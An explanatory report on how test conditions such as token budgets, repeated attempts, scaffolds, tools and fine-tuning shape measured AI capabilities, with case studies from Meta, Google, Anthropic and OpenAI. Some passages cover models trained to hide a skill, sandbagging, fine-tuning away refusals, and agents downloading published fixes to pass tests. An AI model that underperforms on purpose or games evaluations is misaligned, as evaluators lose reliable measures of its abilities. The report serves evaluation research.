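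The computing budget strongly affects time horizons, a popular way to summarise what models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The invented model's horizon would be between 1 and 4 hours with the small budget and between 16 and 64 hours with the large one. AISI saw the same effect in real models when it raised the budget on its cyber tasks from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon for the best models at the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because in May the longest task in the set took a person 12 hours.

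The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

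The time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to whether a model will run out of tokens before finishing it. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest cyber tasks on every attempt, though each takes a human at least eight hours. AISI expects the minimum token budget to change as models improve.

The token limit doesn't cause every failure. In the June study, among runs with feedback, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench had used up their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other SWE-Bench Pro failures ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and more tokens would probably have helped little without another change, such as a different scaffold. A reader who knows only the score and the budget can't tell these two kinds of failure apart, so it helps if testers also state why the runs ended.

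### Why newer models may lose more

Stopping a run early has little effect on the result if the model has already stopped making progress. AISI recalls that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added expense. From about November 2025, AISI and Irregular found that new models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

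Suppose an older model scores 20% with one million tokens and 22% with ten million, while a newer one scores 30% and 50%. The newer model leads by 10 points at the smaller budget and by 28 at the larger one. Testing only at the smaller budget would therefore understate what the older model can do by 2 points and what the newer one can do by 20.

McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones generally kept improving. They then examined individual tasks to explain the gains between generations. On all six benchmarks they could analyse this way, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not. On five of the six, the newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. Hard tasks tend to need long runs, so a small budget hides much of this progress.

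On the other hand, newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks, and a more efficient model loses less to a fixed cap. Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets. Their scores rose more steeply with extra tokens on the capture-the-flag exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but release date made little difference to the slope on the other three benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks had results for only six models, so these patterns could easily change.

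Efficiency rose between two recent models on a harder network attack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, they succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median solution took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. A spending cap of $300 would have cut off at least half of the older model's successful runs and less than half of the newer one's. So a fixed budget works against the newer model when its extra ability lies mainly in tasks that need long runs, but not always.

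### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers can also use extra computing power to run several separate attempts. By the pass@k formula given earlier, a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one success in 20. One report could truthfully give this model's score as 5% (pass@1) and another as 64% (pass@20). The 5% figure is relevant if an actor would get only one chance, and the 64% figure if the actor could try 20 times without risk.

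The formula holds only if every attempt has the same 5% chance of success, which a benchmark average of 5% does not guarantee. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, but its score stays at 5% after 20 attempts. If it instead has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its score rises to 44%.

Actual results can fall far short of the formula. METR cites AlphaCode, an early system for solving programming problems, whose accuracy rose from almost nothing to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. If AlphaCode had been equally likely to solve every problem on each try, its accuracy would have risen from 15% after a thousand tries to nearly 100% long before a million. Some problems were evidently much harder for AlphaCode than others, or impossible for it.

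Repeated attempts at a single task may not be independent either. If the test software blocks a program that the task requires, all 20 attempts fail for the same reason. A real attacker's first failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next 19 less likely to succeed, though passing notes from one attempt to the next may make later attempts more likely to succeed.

More attempts usually use more tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs solved 61% of the questions at least once, compared with 42% for the long run. The difference was only 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short runs. Several fresh starts help when a question needs one good idea, but a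 program that takes hours to build needs an attempt long enough to finish it.

HealthBench showed the biggest difference, from 50% to 78%, but some of it may come from marking errors. A language model marks the answers, and when the researchers compared its marks with those of two stronger models, they found large errors in both directions. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out over many answers, as they would in an average. But pass@k counts a task as solved if any one of the ten attempts passes, so marks that are too high add successes and marks that are too low rarely remove them.

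### Feedback that a real user may not have

Letting models answer repeatedly raised scores on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each one was correct and 9.3 without it. The larger gain requires an answer key, which people with a real research question do not have. McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists.

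Even the smaller gain is somewhat overstated, because the researchers counted any correct answer in a run, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers. But METR cites work in which common ways of choosing, such as majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

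The curves in the June study also cannot fall, because under the scoring rule a run keeps any credit it has earned. Long runs can do harm, but these curves would not show it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the quality of solutions to open-ended tasks as agents use more tokens. The agents improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and a long run eventually does worse than independent attempts with the same number of tokens. Human contestants in past competitions kept improving at an increasing rate. A tester who wants to find the most a model can do should try several ways of dividing the token budget, since the longest single run may not give the highest score.

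### The cost of large budgets, and AISI's 2.5-million-token cap

Large token budgets often cost less than one might expect. At its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to about $20, and close to $100 for a few hard tasks. At $10 a run, attempting each of 71 exercises five times would cost about $3,550, a small sum for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

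Testing quickly becomes more expensive when testers look for the point where more computing power stops improving performance. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would need roughly 660 million tokens per attempt to reach 50%. Testers also have to repeat such runs across many tasks.

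Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. A model that succeeds in 5% of its runs at $10 each has an expected cost per success of $200, which a criminal group could easily afford. For a given task, this figure tends to fall as the budget per run rises, because more runs succeed, but it later rises again because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Evaluators who want to estimate what an attack would cost can reasonably stop raising the budget at the lowest point, though that may be too early to tell whether any well-funded attacker could succeed.

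Testers can also save money by repeating tasks fewer times. In August 2026, AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a tool that ends sampling once the estimate for a task or group of tasks is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may be the most important result of a danger test. It does not shorten individual runs.

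AISI still uses a small budget for its series on time horizons, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives two reasons. Using the same limit for every model lets AISI compare results over several years. And without the cap, the best models fail too few tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and on the sixth as well without it.

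AISI says that the cap understates what these models can do, so readers know not to treat the horizons as upper limits. A score at 2.5 million tokens would be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since AISI has seen models solve some tasks only with 10 or 20 times as many. The cap is much better suited to comparing models, though the choice of budget affects those results too. The later finding of a steeper trend at 50 million tokens shows that measuring with a constant cap can understate how fast models are improving as well as what they can do.

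## What happens when prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning change

Testers can also change the prompt, the tools, the scaffold or the model itself. Early studies found large gains from such changes. More recent studies tested models that developers had already trained to work as agents. In most of them, switching between two good scaffolds made little difference, but a scaffold poorly matched to the model or a fault in the setup could lower a model's score by tens of points.

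### Early measurements, from 2023 and 2024

It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with computing power C₁, and a better prompt or a new tool then raises its score. Let C₂ be the computing power the developer would have needed to reach the same score through training alone. The compute-equivalent gain is

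C₂ / C₁.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as many operations to train (3.1 × 10²³), on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The tools therefore helped at least as much on those tests as a twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even though it could use a translator.

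The gains from changing prompts were similarly uneven. On one set of language tasks, adding a few solved examples improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 26, but on two other sets it was equivalent to only about a doubling. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to about nine times the training compute on some mathematics problems, and less when Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models.

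"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews methods for improving a model after its initial training, such as prompting, tool use and scaffolding. Most of these methods raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The paper reports no new experiments and takes its figures from other papers, often the ones that introduced the methods. Researchers seldom publish methods that failed, so the typical gain from trying a new one is probably smaller.

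In March 2024, METR reported testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, which included building a simple web server, repairing a faulty computer and answering difficult science questions. With a basic scaffold, the raw version succeeded on 5% of them. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points before rounding, about the same as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

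METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose by 8 points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of about 6 points, so the true gain could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to the mid-teens.

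METR concluded only tentatively that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. Its staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may have exaggerated the 26-point difference. They also had no access to GPT-4's weights and did not try many obvious methods. They thought dangerous abilities might have more room for improvement, because OpenAI had probably not trained for them as much.

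### METR's procedure for dealing with failures

In 2024, METR also proposed a procedure for estimating what a moderate amount of further elicitation could achieve. Testers first divide their tasks into a development set, which they can study freely, and a held-out test set.

They begin with basic elicitation. This means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it a scaffold in which it can reason, run commands and keep track of a long job. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever scores highest.

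Next, testers run the model on the development set, read the failed attempts and sort the failures by how easy they are to fix. Some are spurious, such as a refusal or a broken tool, and testers repair these. Others, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix, and testers make an honest attempt to overcome them through training or a better scaffold. METR groups trade-offs separately, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

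Testers repeat this work until they have removed the spurious failures and dealt with the other main causes. If new causes keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important. They then run the held-out test, where they still repair spurious failures or count those runs as successes, but leave the failures they could not fix on the development set. This protects the final score from improvements that work only on tasks the testers have already studied.

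At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. Another team can check this by trying to raise it. A reviewer can also read the transcripts to check whether the testers classified each failure correctly, because a developer who wanted a low score could label a fixable failure as a real limit. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

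### Swapping the scaffold while keeping the model

Several experiments in 2026 ran the same models in different scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used general-assistant questions that call for searching the web and reading files. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used realistic office and software tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished ones. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) mainly used software repairs, and *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covered long AI research tasks.

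| Kind of task | Models and scaffolds | Number of tasks | Runs of each combination | Differences between scaffolds for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant questions | 5 models, 3 scaffolds | 139 | 3 | Up to 28 points |
| Office and software work | 10 models, 7 scaffolds | 274 | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth |
| Software repairs | 7 models, 3 scaffolds | 45 hard tasks; 445 others for four of the models | 1 to 3 | Mostly within about 5 points on the larger set; exceptions of 8 to 14 |
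| AI research | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 36 | 3 | At most 0.035 in the best-of-three score |

Some of these differences are due to chance. Liu and Han measured how much by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. On the 45 hard repairs, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did a typical change of scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. In one run on the 445 other repairs, a model scored 3.4 points lower in one scaffold than in another, a statistically significant difference. In an earlier run, the same model's scores in all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other.

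Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance probably accounts for a good deal of their gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points. Each gap is the highest of seven scores minus the lowest, so chance alone would produce a gap even if all seven scaffolds were equally good.

Plain scaffolds often do as well as elaborate ones. Liu and Han compared Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding product, with mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a command line and little else. Averaged over four models on the larger set, the two differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 36 or 37 of the 45 hard cases in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in a third scaffold, OpenCode. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code changed the result for Claude Opus 5 by no more than one task.

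METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) had reached a similar result by comparing the two commercial products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hardly changed its time horizon.

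One reason may be that companies design these products for users who check on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also warns that it adapted the two products only roughly, and that modest changes might have raised their scores.

### When the scaffold makes a big difference

The largest effects come from particular combinations of model, scaffold and task. On the 445 software repairs, the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when an answer reaches the length limit. 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the length limit causing the lower score, although the rise was not statistically significant.

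OpenCode does well in other settings. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard repairs. In the office tasks of Yao and colleagues, it scored 65.1 with the same Qwen model, the highest of seven scaffolds, while another, Goose, scored 25.9. A tester who chose OpenCode for Qwen because of the office tasks would have understated the model's ability to repair software.

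Faults in the connection between a scaffold and a test can lower scores even more. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a software benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a bigger difference than any in the table. A reader who saw only the 19.1% might conclude that the model could not program.

Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder assistant questions correctly in a simple scaffold and 84% in one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software error in Anthropic's service. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points.

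The simple scaffold also had different tools, with a web browser instead of the search tool and no text editor. The two more structured scaffolds had identical tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount in Starace's statistical model, so the tools may explain much of the gap. More structure could also hurt performance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to write a full plan before starting, clearly less than in either of the other scaffolds.

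Starace ran every model with its reasoning turned off, which may have made the scaffolds matter more. Liu and Han saw a hint of this with another small Qwen model on the hard repairs. Turning off reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in the two elaborate scaffolds. Perhaps the long prompts and extra tools in those scaffolds made up for some of the missing reasoning. However, 11 points is only five tasks out of 45.

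Tools can also make a score too high. When Liu and Han first gave the agents web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the web. Readers who see only "with web access" in a report cannot tell whether the testers took such a precaution.

Some researchers think scaffolds matter more than Liu and Han's results suggest. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models on several agent benchmarks. After controlling for benchmark and cost per run, they found that differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than differences between models. In some cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

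Gundlach and colleagues caution that their results depend on their baseline, a general-purpose scaffold in which a model has to write Python code for every action. If a baseline is clumsy, every alternative looks good by comparison. Most of the other scaffolds also came from the makers of a particular benchmark and may not work as well elsewhere. Liu and Han compared finished products that people use for many kinds of work, so their smaller differences are not surprising. A tester who builds a scaffold in a week may be closer to the situation Gundlach and colleagues describe.

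None of these experiments isolates the prompt, because each scaffold comes with its own instructions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) comes close to testing how a model gets its information, though it measures compliance with banking rules rather than ability. One model handled 93.6% of 156 cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. For two of the four models, the differences between scaffolds were not statistically significant.

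### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

In August 2025, before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, its staff tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

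The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve capture-the-flag exercises in a command line. They trained both versions with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the good ones.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat an approximate expert score of 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

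In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on the hardest exercises rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser rarely helped, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early. Training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting it choose among several possible next steps each added at most four points.

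The fine-tuned versions scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly every test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" danger level in either field, even after this training. OpenAI then released the weights.

OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Wallace and colleagues describe the imagined attacker, the training data and the methods that failed, which helps outsiders judge it. They also acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and fairly small datasets, and that better ones might have raised the scores. Critics can therefore point to specific work that OpenAI left undone.

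In both the cybersecurity result and METR's 2024 result, outside or additional work added little to a model that OpenAI had already trained extensively as an agent. Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, so testers should fine-tune and test a model in the same scaffold.

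### Models trained to hide a skill

Testers normally cannot know how much of a model's ability they have missed. In *The Elicitation Game* and elsewhere, researchers have got around this by training a model to hide a skill and then checking how much of it various methods recover. Because they know what the model can do, they can measure the elicitation gap directly.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained small models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

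Fine-tuning on good examples recovered most of the hidden performance. A single worked solution was often enough for programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took several hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also recovered the skill on others. When the examples contained many mistakes or were hard for the model to imitate, the score stayed below the true level however many examples the researchers added.

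Relying on human-written examples could become a problem once models surpass human experts, because nobody could then write good enough ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found a partial solution, in which testers who can recognise a good answer reward the model for its better attempts. This recovered most of the hidden skill, provided the weak examples used to start the training were not too poor.

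The results may be too encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Still, the experiments suggest that when testers could have fine-tuned a model, failing to elicit a skill by prompting alone is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A report should therefore state whether testers fine-tuned the model and how good their examples were.

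### Why removing refusals can lower a score

Training a model to stop refusing can also make it less capable, because the training changes the same weights the model uses for knowledge and reasoning. Suppose testers train a model on 500 short, compliant answers written by a weaker model. The model may stop refusing, but it may also learn to answer briefly and without checking its work. Its score would then fall on difficult questions it used to answer correctly, even as it rose on questions it used to refuse.

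Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests does not have to make it less capable. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell almost to zero. They found that modest adjustments to the training settings kept its performance on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. An evaluator who skipped those adjustments could have produced a model that answered everything but was less capable than the original.

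As a simple check, testers can run the model on harmless questions of similar difficulty before and after the training. If it scores 75% before and 66% after, they know the model has lost some ability and can try again. The questions should resemble the danger test, because a model could keep its knowledge of science but become worse at long tasks with tools. If the loss remains, testers can report both versions' scores and use the higher one for a rule-out claim.

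### Which ingredients matter most, and whether the gap is shrinking

On present evidence, the biggest gains come from making sure the model attempts the task and the software works. Removing refusals took gpt-oss from zero to above the expert score on one test, and a complete connection to a benchmark added 54 points in another experiment. OpenAI gained 26 points by training GPT-4 as an agent. Tools give the next largest gains, but only where the task needs them. A browser helped gpt-oss with biology but hardly at all with hacking. For software work, switching from one good scaffold to another usually adds a few points at most. Larger token budgets can add more on long tasks.

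The elicitation gap might be shrinking, because developers now do much of the elicitation before testers begin. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, appears to support this. On one set of software repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, so the range fell from 20 points to about 4.

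However, the 33.6% came from an early scaffold, SWE-agent, which is missing from the range for the Opus models. An improved version of SWE-agent with more tools appears in both ranges, and it trailed the best scaffold by 4.6 points with Sonnet and 4.4 with Opus. Most of the apparent shrinkage therefore comes from weak scaffolds dropping out of the comparison. That is still good news for testers who use a modern scaffold, but it is not evidence that newer models are less sensitive to their scaffolds.

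The other evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, though the best model's rate of full task completion still varied by 9 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and found this among Anthropic's models on the easier questions. On the harder questions, the strongest of the three models had the largest gap. Easy questions leave a strong model little room to improve, which may explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness, so a leading model can still depend heavily on its setup.

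Nobody has good data on the overall trend. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extend Davidson and colleagues' estimates over time and concluded that they needed new experiments. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data to say whether scaffolds were improving. The part of the gap due to scaffolds has probably shrunk for programming, which developers train for heavily, while the part due to token budgets has probably grown on long tasks. The trend for dangerous abilities is much less certain, because developers have less reason to train for them and models often refuse the questions.

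Even if newer models have smaller gaps, they can widen the gap for older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds that brought weaker models closer to the strong models' level, and the weaker models gained the most. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model last year could now use a better model to build a scaffold for it that did not exist when the developer tested it.

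## Cases in which a different test setup changed the finding

In the five cases below, from 2024 to 2026, a published finding changed or came into doubt after someone altered the test setup or described it more fully.

### Meta's hacking tests and Google's Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta's set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests ask a model to find a flaw in a short C++ program and write an input that exploits it. The best score was 0.05 out of 1 on the "buffer overflow" tests, in which the program writes more data to a piece of memory than that memory can hold, and 0.24 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were not yet good at these tasks and were unlikely, in their current state, to disrupt hacking or the defence against it.

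Meta's prompt gave the model the whole program and asked for one string in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. The model had no tools and one try. Outsiders could see this setup, and Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, first repeated the test with the same prompt.

They thought the task was unrealistically difficult, because human researchers find flaws by guessing, testing the guess and trying again. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a row of As. The program reads the fifth to eighth characters as the length of the text that follows, so it read four of the As as a length of about 1.1 billion. It rejected the input with an error message, which was never shown to the model.

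Google's system, Project Naptime, gives a model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. The model can take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the software automatically checks whether the attempt worked. The table shows results for one model, GPT-4 Turbo, as the setup changed.

| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 |
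| Meta's prompt, rerun by Google, one answer | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt with better crash detection, one answer | not applicable | 0.32 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 answers | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better crash detection) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, best of 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason, which raised the score for a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71. Asking Meta's question 20 times without them resulted in a score of only 0.20, and all the successes were partial, for inputs of roughly the right length.

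Google doubled the memory corruption score from 0.16 to 0.32, before giving the model any help, by adding AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. Without the tool, a program can misuse memory and keep running, and the tester records the attempt as a failure. Naptime then raised the first-attempt score only slightly, to 0.36, and most of the remaining gain came from further attempts. Counting the best of 20 attempts seems fair here, since a real attacker can also see whether a program crashes.

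The wording of the prompt mattered too. Neither Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests nor Google's first version said that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts. They did not retest GPT-3.5 Turbo with the extra sentence. It had gained almost nothing from Google's Naptime tools on these tests, scoring 0.21 with them and 0.19 with Meta's prompt, also with 20 attempts. A weak model may be unable to use so many tools together reliably.

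Google's memory corruption scores were also somewhat too high. Many of the programs contained a check that made them crash on almost any unexpected character, so a model could succeed without finding the intended flaw. Removing the check lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best-of-20 score in Naptime from 0.76 to 0.55. Meta's prompt scored 0.12 on the corrected programs with one answer.

Anyone who read only Meta's paper would have thought GPT-4 Turbo could hardly ever exploit a flaw in a short program, when in fact it could solve every one of the buffer overflow tests. Meta's broader forecast held up better, since the Project Zero team also thought these systems needed substantial progress before they could make a difference to a security researcher's daily work. Much of that work is figuring out where to look for flaws, whereas each test exercise is certain to contain one.

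### Anthropic's missing techniques

Some of Anthropic's early danger tests, like Meta's prompt, lacked room to reason and repeated attempts. In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus had not crossed the threshold for dangerous autonomy when tested under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards.

The policy and the report discussed elicitation but did not state outright whether the model could reason step by step before answering. One outside reviewer read both documents, talked to Anthropic's staff and concluded that it could.

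In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. A reviewer then published a correction, because he had formed a wrong impression of at least some of the tests despite looking more closely than almost any ordinary reader would.

This case has only one score, so it doesn't show how much a different setup would have changed the result. Anthropic said it believed its elicitation gap was small, while the reviewer thought this was in tension with the company's earlier statements. Either view could be right. On Google's buffer overflow tests, the richer setup greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results but barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so the effect of leaving out a technique depends heavily on the model and the task. Step-by-step reasoning would have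 added little if Claude 3 Opus failed because the tasks were far beyond it, but it might have added a lot if the model usually failed near the end of a task.

Anthropic could have largely settled the question inexpensively by rerunning a sample of the failed tasks with reasoning and ten attempts each, then publishing both sets of scores. It stated only that the gap is small, so outsiders have to trust its judgement about something it had just admitted to neglecting.

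### OpenAI's o3 and the Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 lists a score of 59% for the model on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. The older o1 also scored 59%. OpenAI said it used a "single select multiple choice" format, in which the model picks one correct answer.

OpenAI's report alone would have led a reader to conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at the kind of virology work covered by SecureBio's test. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When it later tested both models that way, o3 clearly did better, scoring 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes the case as part of a wider audit of model reports.

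All-or-nothing marking can magnify a small difference between models. Suppose a model must judge all five statements in a question correctly to get credit. A model that is right about each statement 85% of the time, independently, gets 44% of questions right (0.85⁵). A model that is right 81% of the time gets 35%, so a four-point difference per statement becomes a nine-point difference on the test.

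Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. That is plausible, although 59% would be a low score for saturation. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

Unlike the first two cases, this one involves a change in test format. Nobody tried harder to elicit o3's abilities, and the second scores were lower than the first. The case still belongs here because readers again saw a score whose meaning depended on test conditions that the report did not explain. OpenAI named the format, but a reader unfamiliar with the test could not tell that the format might hide a difference between the two models.

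OpenAI could have explained that picking one answer is easier than finding all the correct ones. It gave a clear explanation of this kind for another biology test, ProtocolQA, which it changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. It could not have warned readers that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method only after the o3 report.

The same error can affect comparisons between models and people. Reed and colleagues chart human experts' scores on the virology test beside Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the experts' scores come from the harder format and the model's from the easier one. They warn of this mismatch in the caption. Without the warning, the chart would make the model look better against the experts than it should.

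### GPT-5.6 Sol and an outside team's harness

In July 2026, OpenAI changed two settings, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%. This was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

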